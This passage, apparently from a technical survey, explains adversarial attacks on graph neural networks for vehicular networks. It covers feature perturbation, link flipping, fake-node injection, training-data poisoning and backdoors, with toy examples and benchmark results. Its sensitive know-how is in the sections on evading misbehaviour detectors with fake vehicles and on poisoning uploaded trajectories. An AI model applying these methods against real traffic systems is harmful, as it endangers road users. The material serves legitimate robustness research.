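The norm in the objective is the spectral norm, the most a matrix can stretch any vector of length 1. For continuous features, the limit on size is already the natural budget, so removing the ReLUs is the only approximation.

The theorem gives a solution in closed form. If d_u is node u's number of links, including its self-link, then

ΔX*_ui = √γ · √( d_u / Σ_v d_v ) · (w₁)_i

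where w₁ is the combination of features that W amplifies most. Every node's features move in the same direction w₁, and the size of the move is proportional to the square root of the node's degree. The degrees depend only on the graph and w₁ only on the learned weights, hence the name "separation principle".

The proof uses the fact that Âs = s, where s is the vector with entries √d_u. Row u of Â multiplied by s is the sum of √d_v / √(d_u d_v) over u and its neighbours, which is d_u terms of 1/√d_u, or √d_u. The pattern s therefore passes through every layer unchanged. In a connected graph, all other patterns in a perturbation (the remaining eigenvectors of Â) shrink at each layer, so the attacker puts the whole budget into s, regardless of the number of layers. The same reasoning applied to the features selects w₁.

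The toy graph has one feature and a weight of 1, so only the spread over nodes remains to be chosen. The counts are 4 for R and 2 for each vehicle, 10 in total, which puts √(4/10) = 0.632 on R and √(2/10) = 0.447 on each vehicle. Measuring output movement as the square root of the summed squared changes in the four scores gives the following for two layers:

| Perturbation of size 1 | Output movement |
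|---|---|
| 0.632 on R, 0.447 on each vehicle | 1 |
| 0.5 on every node | 0.987 |
| 0.577 on each vehicle, nothing on R | 0.776 |
| 1 on R | 0.634 |
| 1 on one vehicle | 0.492 |
| 0.707 on a, −0.707 on b | 0.25 |

The optimal perturbation outperforms changing any single node by a wide margin, but outperforms an equal spread across the nodes by just over 1%. Changing all nodes in the same direction matters most here, because opposite changes at a and b largely cancel. The third row describes an attacker who controls the vehicles but not the roadside unit. For such cases, Mafi and colleagues apply the square-root rule to the controlled nodes and set the perturbation to zero on the rest. They present this as a heuristic, but it is optimal in this symmetric example.

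Road graphs do not always meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes undirected links, which excludes interference graphs where j disturbs k but k does not disturb j. It also assumes a connected graph. If traffic splits into clusters out of radio range of each other, the pattern s confined to any one cluster is equally effective, and the attacker can concentrate the whole budget there.

### Speed, damage and transfer

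Mafi and colleagues call the resulting attack SepAttack. For a single target, they use a variant that replaces the degree pattern with the target's own column of Â^L, and w₁ with the direction that separates the target's true class from the runner-up. On the Cora citation network, with five feature flips on the target itself, this variant changed the classification of 23.0% of targets and took 5 milliseconds per target. The attack of Zügner and colleagues changed 19.5% and took 352 milliseconds per target, while integrated gradients changed 13.0% and took 154 seconds. On CiteSeer, the variant was about 35 times faster than the attack of Zügner and colleagues, compared with about 70 times on Cora.

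The lead in success rate deserves some caution. For a fixed pair of classes, the targeted variant ranks flips by the same formula that Zügner and colleagues derived in 2018. The difference probably arises because SepAttack uses the weights of the model under attack, while the older method was designed around a separately trained surrogate and a rule on which features may be added. Mafi and colleagues also ran integrated gradients with only three points on the path, compared with 20 in Wu and colleagues' illustration.

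When SepAttack could change every node, a perturbation of size 10 lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 28.1% on Cora-ML and from 86.1% to 42.4% on PubMed. The attack needed both the right feature direction and the right spread over nodes. Accuracy hardly changed when the spread was kept but the feature direction was random. It fell by about 11 points when the direction was kept but the amounts and signs across the nodes were random. Changing every node equally in the right direction lowered accuracy to within 3 to 10 points of the full attack's result. As in the toy graph, weighting by degree helps, but most of the drop comes from moving the nodes' features the same way.

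SepAttack's reported transfer of 97% to 104% is the drop in accuracy on another model divided by the drop on the model for which the attack was computed. On Cora-ML and PubMed, four other graph network designs lost about as much accuracy as the original. Mafi and colleagues attribute this to the degree factor, which is the same for every model on a given graph, and to a direction w₁ that the models largely share. But PGD and the single gradient step transferred almost as completely on the same data, and PGD did more damage to the original model, so near-perfect transfer is not a special strength of SepAttack. On binary features, SepAttack's transfer fell to between 20% and 73% in their table (21% to 69% in their text), while PGD kept 64% to 92%.

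### What the optimum leaves out

The theorem maximises how far the output moves, not the number of wrong decisions. In the toy graph, the two-layer scores are 0.088 for R, 0.303 for a and b, and −0.447 for c. Subtracting the optimal pattern with size 0.9 pushes R, a and b below zero, making three decisions wrong. Adding it moves the output just as far but changes no decision. Mafi and colleagues try both signs and keep the more harmful one. Output movement is a more natural objective for a forecast or a transmit power, where the size of an error matters directly, but their experiments cover only classification.

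Removing the ReLUs can also give misleading results. The optimum of the relaxed problem is not, in general, an upper bound on what any attack can do to the real network, although Mafi and colleagues state that it is. For example, a network on a single node with feature x could compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in its first layer and add them in its second. The linear version has W = 0 and predicts that changing x has no effect, but the real output is |x|. Mafi and colleagues' own results show a milder problem on PubMed at the largest budget, where adding the same amount to every feature of every node did slightly more harm than the supposed optimum.

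They also tested three small networks of web pages, where linked pages tend to belong to different classes, and SepAttack had the highest average error rate on all three. However, they report the largest eigenvalue of Â for these networks as about 2.2 to 2.3, although their proof shows that it cannot exceed 1. Either the experiments used a different matrix or the reported values are wrong, so the results provide little evidence about the theorem.

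For a road, the bigger gap is in the threat model, because the full attack makes small, coordinated false changes to the features of every node, and these networks have thousands of nodes. Features in different units would also need scaling before one size limit could apply to all of them. Even then, w₁ may combine a higher speed with a position that contradicts it, which a plausibility check would catch.

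### Training against the worst direction

The closed form also allows a faster training procedure, which Mafi and colleagues call SepAT. Ordinary adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack such as PGD inside every training step. SepAT instead computes ΔX* from the current weights and adds a penalty for the difference between the model's outputs on X and on X + ΔX*, and another for X − ΔX*. Shrinking W would not help, because the gaps between the class scores would shrink by the same factor as the attack's effect.

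Under SepAttack at size 10, SepAT raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on CiteSeer, but lowered accuracy on clean data by 0.5 and 1.7 points. On PubMed, it raised accuracy under attack by only 2.0 points and lowered accuracy on clean data by 2.2 points. These figures depend heavily on the set-up. In another experiment by Mafi and colleagues, which split the data differently, an undefended Cora model had 65.4% accuracy under the same attack at the same size. They acknowledge that they did not test SepAT against attacks that adapt to it by using other directions.

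*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on how vulnerable a network is to feature attacks on average, and uses it to design a network whose weight matrices stay close to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix stretches no direction more than another, so the attacker has no especially damaging w₁ to find.

### Where to place a change and whom to attack

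SepAttack makes the largest changes to the features of the nodes with the most links. Wu and colleagues found that nodes with more neighbours are harder to attack, and the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues suggests the same. These results can both hold because the SepAttack theorem is about the node whose features the attacker alters, while the finding of Wu and colleagues is about the node whose output the attacker wants to get wrong.

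Suppose again that R has links to 49 vehicles instead of three. A change of size 1 in R's features moves the outputs of the whole two-layer network by 0.611, while the same change at one vehicle moves them by 0.274, so an attacker clearly has more effect by falsifying R's features. But R's own score is now much harder to change through a vehicle. One vehicle with false features shifts it by 0.052, down from 0.265 with three vehicles, because the other 48 dilute its message.

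Falsifying R's own feature still changes R's score by 0.49, because the change travels out to all 49 vehicles and back. This large effect is peculiar to a star-shaped graph, where the vehicles have no other links. If every node in a network has the same count d, a node's own feature has a weight of exactly 1/d in its two-layer score. A target's score is therefore hard to change in dense traffic, even by falsifying the target's own data.

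## Adding and removing links

In the toy graph, vehicle c cannot affect a's one-layer score by misreporting its own feature, because no link joins them. Adding a link between them would include c's feature in a's score, so the score can change even if every feature in the graph is true.

To flip a pair of nodes means to add a link between them if there is none and to remove it if there is one. Let P_uv be 1 if the attacker flips the pair (u, v) and 0 otherwise. With the features and the trained model fixed, the attacker's problem is

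maximise Loss( f(X, A′), y ) subject to Σ_{u<v} P_uv ≤ Δ and P_uv ∈ {0, 1}

where A′_uv = A_uv + (1 − 2A_uv) · P_uv.

An attacker can try every possible set of link flips only when the budget is very small. Among 200 vehicles there are 200 · 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, so testing every single flip is easy. But there are 198 million sets of two flips and about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ sets of five. At a million graphs per second, testing every set of five would take more than 800,000 years, while the vehicles broadcast new positions every tenth of a second. Even if the attacker can flip only the 199 pairs that include one particular vehicle, there are about 2.5 billion sets of five, which would take 41 minutes to test at the same speed.

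### One new link

A link between a and c raises each vehicle's count of links, including the self-link, from 2 to 3. Vehicle a's one-layer score becomes

1/3 + 0.2/√(3·4) − 2/√(3·3) = 0.333 + 0.058 − 0.667 = −0.276

The score was 0.571 before the flip, so a single flip is enough for the detector to flag a. Without the link, a's own feature would have to fall from 1 to below −0.141 for the detector to make the same decision. An attacker can only make that change by controlling a's messages or deceiving its satellite receiver. Adding the link requires no false data from a. In a graph built from reported positions, c could create the link by claiming to be near a. This also benefits c, whose score rises from −0.929 to −0.276.

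To apply a gradient here, the attacker has to imagine a fraction p of a link, with p between 0 and 1. The score is then

(1 − 2p)/(2 + p) + 0.1/√(2 + p)

Its slope at p = 0 is −1.268, which predicts a score of 0.571 − 1.268 = −0.697 for a whole link. The true drop is 0.846, so the gradient overstates it by half. Most of the error comes from the division by link counts. At p = 0 both counts are still 2, and the gradient gives c's feature a weight of 1/2. A whole link raises both counts to 3, which reduces the weight to 1/3. The rest arises because the weights on a's own feature and on R's shrink less than the initial slope implies.

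The toy graph has six pairs, so it is easy to compare the prediction with the truth for all of them:

| Flip | a's score predicted by the gradient | a's actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a–c | −0.697 | −0.276 |
| Add b–c | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Remove R–b or R–c | 0.580 | 0.582 |
| Remove R–a | 0.777 | 1.000 |
| Add a–b | 0.803 | 0.724 |

An attacker who wants node a flagged would choose a–c from either column. The gradient would mislead one who wants a to look as normal as possible, because it favours a link to b when cutting a off from the roadside unit works much better.

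### Greedy choice by gradient

The simplest practical attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix A, reverses its sign for links that already exist, and flips the entry with the largest resulting value, which adds or removes that link. It then recomputes the gradient on the altered graph and repeats until the budget of flips runs out.

Recomputing matters because one flip can change the effect of another. Removing only the link between R and c raises a's score by 0.011. Once a and c are linked, the same removal lowers a's score from −0.276 to −0.417, because c then has fewer links and its feature gets more weight at a. An attacker who ranked all the flips only once, at the start, would miss this.

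The gradient still predicts the effect of a flip poorly. When Zügner and colleagues plotted it against the actual change in loss for individual entries of A, it was often far off and in some cases had the wrong sign. Applying each candidate flip and measuring the result is safer, but for 200 vehicles it takes up to 19,900 runs of the model to choose each flip. Nettack, the algorithm that Zügner and colleagues built, reduces the computation by running this exact check on a simpler model.

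### Nettack

The simpler model is the linear surrogate Â²XW from the section on features, trained on the clean graph. For a target t with current class c, Nettack tries to increase

max_{c′≠c} [Â²XW]_tc′ − [Â²XW]_tc

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the current one. Each round has three steps:

1. List the link flips and feature flips that the rules allow.
2. Compute the lead that each of them would produce.
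3. Apply the best one, whether it is a link or a feature.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out. The method is still greedy, and its scores are exact only for the surrogate.

Step 2 is fast because a link flip leaves XW unchanged, so only row t of Â² needs an update. If Ã = A + I and d_u is node u's count of links including the self-link, an entry of that row is

[Â²]_tu = ( Σ_k Ã_tk Ã_ku / d_k ) / √(d_t d_u)

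The sum runs over all two-step routes between t and u, where k is the middle node. Flipping the pair (m, n) can change only the terms in which k is m or n, and the counts of those two nodes, so the update takes the same short time however large the graph is.

In the toy graph, the routes for the entry that links a to itself run through a and R, so the entry is (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.375. After a gains a link to c, the term for a falls to 1/3, c adds a term of 1/3, and the entry falls to (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/3)/3 = 0.306. Updating the other three entries in the same way lowers the two-layer score from 0.303 to −0.151.

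Step 1 applies the rule on which features may appear together and a test of the degree distribution. Many social and citation networks roughly follow a power law, in which the number of nodes with d links is proportional to d^(−α). Zügner and colleagues fit one power law to the clean graph, another to the altered graph and a third to both together. They allow a flip only if the separate fits describe the data hardly better than the shared one, with a likelihood-ratio statistic below 0.004. This threshold is so strict that two lists of degrees drawn at random from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time. A flip changes only two nodes' degrees, so this statistic also takes constant time to update.

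The test would offer little protection on a road, because the number of vehicles within radio range depends on local traffic density, and there is no particular reason to expect it to follow a power law. Vehicle m's single false position in the earlier example would score 0.

Nettack needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify a target. Flipping links was more effective than flipping features, and combining them worked best. Zügner and colleagues then retrained a graph convolutional network on each altered graph and counted how many targets it still classified correctly. The attack could make at most two more changes than the target had links.

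| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient sign method | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack on the target itself | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The gradient method did almost as well as Nettack on the citation networks, but its errors made it much less effective on the network of political blogs. Attacks through neighbours were far weaker. This matters for vehicles because a dishonest vehicle usually controls only its own messages.

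These figures come from retrained models, while a vehicular model usually stays fixed as the traffic changes. Günnemann reports results for a fixed model on Cora-ML, where Nettack changed the prediction for almost every target by adding or removing at most half as many links as the target had. The altered graphs also misled other kinds of model. A direct attack remained effective when Nettack had access to only the 10% of the graph nearest the target, which is the kind of local view a vehicle's receiver provides. An attack through neighbours needed about 75% of the graph.

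### Fractional links

Nettack attacks one target at a time. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) attacks the whole graph by letting every P_uv take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The loss then has a gradient with respect to all the variables together, so the projected gradient method from the previous section applies.

For link flips, the projection subtracts one number μ from all the values and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. If the sum is within the budget Δ after clipping alone, μ is 0. Otherwise, a bisection search quickly finds the μ that makes the sum exactly Δ. For example, suppose three candidate flips have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 after a gradient step and the budget is 1. Subtracting μ = 0.267 gives 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033, which add up to 1.

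A link is either present or absent, so the attacker has to convert the fractional values to whole flips at the end. Xu and colleagues treat each value as the probability of a flip. They draw 20 random graphs, discard those that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest. In the example, 23% of the draws would contain two or more flips and exceed the budget of one.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a fixed graph convolutional network, with a budget of 5% of the links. The attack raised the error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy attack. On CiteSeer, it raised the error rate from 28.9% to 37.1%, compared with 34.6% for the greedy attack. A rule of thumb that deletes links within classes and adds links between them, without using the model, raised the error rates to only 18.9% on Cora and 29.8% on CiteSeer. They also describe a version for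 models that the operator retrains.

The relaxation has the same flaw as the gradient. The search optimises the loss of a graph with fractional links, but the graphs sampled at the end have whole links and may do less damage. At p = 0.5, the link from a to c leaves a's score at 0.063, which is still "normal", although the whole link flips the decision.

### Graphs with too many pairs

The 19,900 variables for 200 vehicles take up about 80 kilobytes, at four bytes each. For a city with 100,000 vehicles there would be five billion variables and 20 gigabytes, before counting the memory for their gradients. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid storing them all. Their method has the unwieldy name of projected randomized block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD, and works as follows:

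1. Draw a random block of b pairs and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step for these pairs only, and project so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget.
3. Keep the pairs whose probability is above zero and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, replace the half of the block with the lowest values.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and refine the probabilities of those that remain.
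5. Draw whole flips from the probabilities, as in the method of Xu and colleagues.

The memory needed beyond the model itself depends on b and no longer on the square of the number of nodes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) gives typical settings for a citation network of 169,000 papers: a block of one million pairs, 200 rounds with replacement and 50 without. That network has about 14 billion pairs. Even if each of the 200 rounds with replacement drew a completely new block, the search would examine only 1.4% of the pairs.

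It succeeds anyway, presumably because many different flips do similar harm and the attacker needs only some of them. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the links, PR-BCD reduced accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while the version that stores every pair reduced it to 66.2%. On a graph of 2.4 million products, altering roughly 2% of the links reduced accuracy to below 60%, about the level of a model that ignores links. Against single targets, Geisler and colleagues found PR-BCD slightly stronger than Nettack, which they attribute to Nettack's linear surrogate. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) builds on the same method to attack training data.

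The choice of loss turned out to matter as much as the search. Attackers commonly maximise the average cross-entropy, which keeps growing as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Geisler and colleagues found that with a small budget such an attack spends many of its flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies, so the loss rises while the accuracy barely moves. Counting only the nodes that are still correct doubled the damage of a greedy attack. It hardly helped the relaxed attack, perhaps because nodes drop out of the loss as soon as they cross the boundary and then drift back. For that attack they use

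tanh( max_{c′≠c} z_c′ − z_c )

where z_c is the model's score for the correct class c. This function is steepest near the decision boundary and flattens out on both sides, so the search concentrates on nodes that a few flips can change and pushes them safely across.

With the better loss, the greedy attack that stores every pair reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to 64.1%, slightly below the relaxed attack's 66.2%. Xu and colleagues had found the relaxed attack stronger, so its advantage over greedy search is less certain than their results alone suggest.

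None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best set of flips. Geisler and colleagues point out that the accuracy they measure is only an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst attack. PR-BCD also needs usable gradients, and a hard distance threshold blocks them.

### Why attacks join dissimilar nodes

In the toy graph, linking a to b, which has the same feature, raises a's score, while linking a to c makes it negative. Message passing averages a node with its neighbours, so a neighbour with very different features moves the average most. Removing a link can only take away an existing neighbour's influence. Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, used explanation methods to find the most important nodes in a graph and rewired the links among them. Across three model designs, adding links between classes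 did more harm than removing links within a class.

Günnemann describes an analysis that compared the nodes Nettack connected to its targets with the nodes of the whole graph. The connected nodes had less similar features and fewer links, and they lay nearer the edge of the network. Günnemann suggests that the number of links matters because dividing by counts gives more weight to neighbours with few links. The toy graph supports this. If c already had a count of 50, a new link to it would lower a's score only to 0.229, and the detector would still classify a as normal. Nettack tended to remove links to well-connected nodes.

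A later attack used these patterns to predict harmful flips on new graphs without access to the model. It often worked, though less well than Nettack. Günnemann warns that all this evidence comes from Nettack and that other attacks might show quite different patterns.

The preference for dissimilar nodes depends on what the model has learned about neighbours. It should disappear, or even reverse, in graphs where linked nodes normally differ. GraphSAGE, one of the designs Chanda and colleagues tested, has separate weights for a node's own features and for the average of its neighbours' features. Suppose training has set these weights to 1 and −1. A vehicle with feature value 1 and one neighbour with value −1 then scores 2. Adding a second neighbour with value −1 leaves the score at 2, while adding one with value 1 lowers it to 1. An attacker trying to lower the score would therefore link the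 vehicle to a similar node.

Vehicular graphs contain links between similar nodes and links between dissimilar ones. Vehicles in the same queue have similar speeds, while vehicles passing on opposite carriageways are close together but have opposite headings. When a model allocates subchannels, two pairs that interfere with each other should usually get different ones, so the correct outputs of linked nodes normally differ. The attacks of Zügner, Xu and Geisler and their colleagues were mostly tested on citation networks, where papers tend to cite papers on the same subject, so the results provide little evidence about which links an attacker would choose on an interference graph. A defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes could also cut many legitimate links between vehicles travelling in opposite directions.

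### Adding nodes

If an attacker adds nodes with features X_I, links V to the existing nodes and links A_I among themselves, the input becomes

X′ = [ X ; X_I ] and A′ = [ A, V ; Vᵀ, A_I ]

where a semicolon starts a new row of blocks. The original X and A remain intact inside the larger matrices.

Suppose the attacker adds a fake vehicle f to the toy graph and links it only to a. Then f has a count of 2 and a has a count of 3, and a's one-layer score is 0.391 + 0.408·x_f. With x_f = −2, the same feature as c, the score is −0.425. The fake vehicle lowers the score more than the link to c, which gave −0.276, because f has no other neighbours and its feature therefore gets a larger weight. Two fake vehicles with the milder feature −0.5, each linked only to a, also make the score negative.

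*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* generalises this advantage. Instead of adding a link between nodes u and v, an attacker can always insert a new node connected to both and choose its features so that u gets exactly the same output. Adjusting those features further can only increase the damage, so for a linear model with small budgets, the best attack with new nodes is at least as harmful as the best attack that changes the existing graph. The theorem counts one new node as equal to one changed link, although the new node brings at least two links. Whether this is a fair comparison depends on how hard it is to obtain an identity.

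### Choosing links and features for new nodes

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, split the problem in two. They first choose the links, using a score for each existing node v:

λ_v = k₁/√(d_v · d) + k₂/d_v

Here d_v is the node's number of links, d is the limit on links per new node, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The two terms match the two common ways of weighting neighbours, which divide by the square root of both nodes' link counts or by the node's own count. Nodes with few links score highest. The attack also gives more weight to nodes that a surrogate model classifies confidently, since attacking a node that is already misclassified gains nothing.

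The second stage optimises the new nodes' features by gradient. If p_v is the surrogate's probability for the correct class of v, the plain loss ln p_v has a slope of 1/p_v, which becomes very large for nodes that are already misclassified. Zou and colleagues instead minimise max(r + ln p_v, 0)², which drops to zero once p_v falls below e^(−r). They also pass each feature through a sine function scaled to the permitted range, because clipping would leave a feature stuck at the limit with no gradient to move it back. The attack adds the nodes in batches and repeats both stages for each batch.

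The main test used a competition dataset of 659,574 papers and the competition's 12 best defences. The attack could add 500 nodes with up to 88 links each. It reduced the defences' weighted average accuracy from 68.57% to 60.49%, more than twice the reduction that the best competition entry achieved. On another citation network, it reduced accuracy across seven models from 71.34% to 58.53%. Choosing links by λ_v almost doubled the damage compared with spreading them evenly over the targets.

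The 500 nodes make up less than 0.1% of the graph, but at 88 links each they would add 44,000 links, or 1.5% of the original number.

### When new nodes stand out

Freely optimised features have a cost for the attacker. As the search continues, the new nodes become less and less similar to their targets. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* measures this by comparing a node's features with the weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

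h_u = cos( X_u, Σ_j X_j / √(d_j d_u) )

where the sum runs over u's neighbours and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. After a standard injection attack, a cluster of nodes appeared with values of h_u far outside the original distribution. A defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes then eliminates most of the damage. Under idealised assumptions about the features, the paper proves that such a defence makes new nodes less harmful than the added links they imitate.

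The attacker can respond by making similarity part of the objective:

maximise Loss( f(X′, A′), y ) + λ · (average of h_u over the new nodes)

A larger λ (unrelated to the λ_v of Zou and colleagues) makes the new nodes blend in better but gives the attacker less freedom to do harm. According to the paper's experiments with 38 defence models on six benchmarks, this version broke defences that had stopped earlier injection attacks.

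An attacker may not need the extra term. The attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) leaves the features unchanged and connects nodes from other graphs. In that dataset, these nodes represent real users. Similarity between neighbours barely changed, and for some models it rose with the size of the attack. No altered graph fell below the lowest similarity in the training data, so a simple similarity cut-off would not have caught any of them.

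### Fake vehicle identities

In a vehicular network, the obvious form of this attack is to add fake vehicles, and two of the usual limits on new nodes apply fairly directly. The attacker can add only as many nodes as it has valid identifiers to use at once, and the nodes' features must pass the plausibility checks. Features copied from real traffic would be harder to detect than optimised ones, as with the real users in the graph transformer experiments, but they would probably do less damage per vehicle.

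The limit on links has no such simple counterpart. Zou and colleagues pick each new node's neighbours one at a time, while a fake vehicle gets every neighbour within range of the position it claims. In the toy graph, if f's position also puts it in range of the roadside unit, f gains a link to R and f's weight at a falls from 0.408 to 0.333. With x_f = −2, a's score is −0.282 instead of −0.425, almost the same as with a link to c. The attacker can choose only the position, and the best one is likely to be near a target with few other neighbours, such as a car on a quiet road.

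## Attacks on the training data

An attacker who cannot access a model while it runs may still be able to tamper with its training data. Navigation services collect trajectories from the public's vehicles and phones. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that any malicious user, or anyone with a hacked device, can upload false ones. Each time an operator retrains on such data, the attacker gets another opportunity. In federated learning, the operator cannot inspect the training data.

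*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls a global poisoning attack an availability attack and a targeted one an integrity attack.

### Training inside the attack

A poisoning attacker chooses a graph, and the operator then trains on it. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write this as one problem nested in another. As a maximisation, it is

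maximise Loss_attack( f_θ*(X, A′) ) over all A′ in Φ, where θ* minimises Loss_train( f_θ(X, A′) )

The inner problem is ordinary training. To solve the outer problem by brute force, the attacker would have to train a new model for every candidate graph. With 200 vehicles, choosing the first link flip would take 19,900 training runs. Nettack avoids this by computing its changes against a surrogate model with fixed weights.

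In the toy graph, false links added before training can reverse the sign of the detector's learned weight. Suppose the detector's score is now w times a vehicle's one-layer sum. Training chooses w to minimize the squared error between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for the honest vehicles a and b and −1 for the dishonest vehicle c. On the true graph, this gives w = 1.37. If the attacker adds links from c to both a and b before training, w becomes −5.84.

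| Graph used for training | Graph in use afterwards | Score of a and b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.78 | −1.27 |
| True | Poisoned | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 1.09 | −0.74 |
| Poisoned | True | −3.33 | 5.43 |

An operator who checks the poisoned model on its own training graph will find that it classifies all three vehicles correctly. On the true graph, however, the model flags both honest vehicles and clears c. A single false link between a and c was enough to fool the already trained model, but adding that link to the training graph only lowers w to 1.19, and the resulting model still classifies all three vehicles correctly on the true graph.

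Zügner and Günnemann measure the attacker's loss on the poisoned graph. A vehicular model runs on new graphs after training, so an attacker would want to maximise the loss on those instead.

### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann's algorithm, Metattack, treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure, much like the learning rate, and computes how the loss after training responds to a change in it. A training step is

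θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α · ∇_θ Loss_train(θ_t, A)

Every step uses A, so the final weights θ_T depend on A too. The chain rule then splits the gradient into two parts:

dLoss/dA = ∂Loss/∂A + (∂Loss/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

The first part is what an evasion attacker computes with the weights held fixed. The second is the effect that passes through training, and the algorithm finds it by differentiating each training step in turn:

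dθ_{t+1}/dA = dθ_t/dA − α · d/dA [ ∇_θ Loss_train(θ_t, A) ]

The whole expression is the meta-gradient. The attack uses it as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and let it predict the labels that the attacker does not have.
2. Restart the surrogate from random weights and train it for 100 steps on the current graph, keeping a record of every step.
3. Compute the meta-gradient of the loss on the predicted labels for every pair of nodes, and reverse its sign where a link already exists.
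4. Flip the pair with the largest value, provided that no node loses its last link and the graph still passes Nettack's test of the degree distribution.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The surrogate is Nettack's linear model with a softmax on its output. In the experiments, the attacker knew the features, the links and the training labels (10% of the nodes) but nothing about the victim model. Zügner and Günnemann then trained graph convolutional networks on the altered graphs. With 5% of the links changed, their error rates were:

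| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| Rule of thumb: delete links within classes, add links between them | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient without the effect through training | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Metattack, loss on the training labels | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Metattack, loss on predicted labels | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

Without the second part of the gradient, the attack had almost no effect. The rule of thumb did little better on the citation networks, although it used all the true labels. This is puzzling, because 71% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were also new links between classes. Zügner and Günnemann compared the added links with the original ones by path length, centrality and degree, and found no clear difference. They did not explain what makes these particular links so destructive, which makes it harder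 to filter them out of a training set.

On CiteSeer, the poisoned networks did worse than a simple classifier that ignores links altogether.

Another experiment showed that the damage was mainly in the trained weights. After Metattack had altered 25% of the links in Cora-ML, a model with clean weights still reached 83% accuracy on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the original. A model with poisoned weights reached only 52%, even on the original graph. Restoring the true links after training therefore recovers little accuracy, as in the last row of the toy example.

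The method needs a lot of information and memory. It computes a value for every pair of nodes and stores the whole training run. Cutting the run to 10 steps made the attack much weaker. When the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes, the error rate on Cora-ML still rose to 21.2%, but on CiteSeer it rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%.

### Other models and moving graphs

In later tests, the damage does not always come from the trained weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) tested Metattack, with a budget of 10% of the links, on two systems that feed a graph into a language model. On Cora, poisoning lowered the accuracy of one of them, LLaGA, from 89% to 79%, while altering the graph only after training (evasion) lowered it to 44%. The largest relative loss from Metattack's poisoning was 12% in the paper's table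 (11% in its text), compared with 51% for evasion.

This reverses the earlier pattern. A likely reason is that the language model's weights stayed frozen and only a small component that translates the graph for it was retrained, so the attack had less to corrupt. How much of a model an operator retrains may matter as much as the choice of training data.

Changes in the graph over time also make poisoning harder. According to *LoReTTA* (2025), which presents a poisoning attack on graphs with timestamped links, methods designed for static graphs are ineffective on such graphs. If training data consists of separate snapshots, a false link affects only the snapshot that contains it. Vehicle m's false position would therefore have to recur in much of the training data to shift the model's weights.

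Traffic models can also make the meta-gradient undefined. Wang and colleagues note that many include hard limits, such as a minimum and maximum green time for a signal. The trained solution can have a kink where a limit starts or stops binding. In their small example, the inner problem finds the smallest y that is at least x and at least −x, which is |x|, and the attacker wants to increase x + 2y. This objective has no gradient at x = 0, but it rises by 3 per unit if x increases and by 1 per unit if x decreases. Their method compares these one-sided slopes and takes the better direction.

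It also lets the attacker aim for a specific fault in the model, such as classifying trucks as bikes. The demonstration targets a lane-change detector and gives the attacker full access to its data and design. The detector is a support vector machine, so the result is little evidence about graph neural networks.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a response that a model learns to give only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) states the goal as two conditions. If F is the clean model, F̃ the backdoored one, δ the trigger and y_t the output the attacker wants, then

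F̃(x) = F(x) and F̃(x ⊕ δ) = y_t

where ⊕ stands for inserting the trigger. Yang and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The attacker takes a small share of the training samples, inserts the trigger and changes their labels to y_t. The operator trains on the mixture, and the attacker later presents the trigger to the running model.

Both conditions can hold at once because honest data often leaves part of a model undetermined. Suppose each vehicle in the original toy graph has a second feature, a status flag that is 0 in all honest traffic. Honest samples then do not constrain the flag's weight. If poisoned samples push that weight to 2, vehicle c can raise its one-layer score from −0.929 to 0.071 by setting its flag to 1, and the detector classifies it as normal. When every flag is 0, the scores are unchanged, so a test on clean data does not detect the poisoning.

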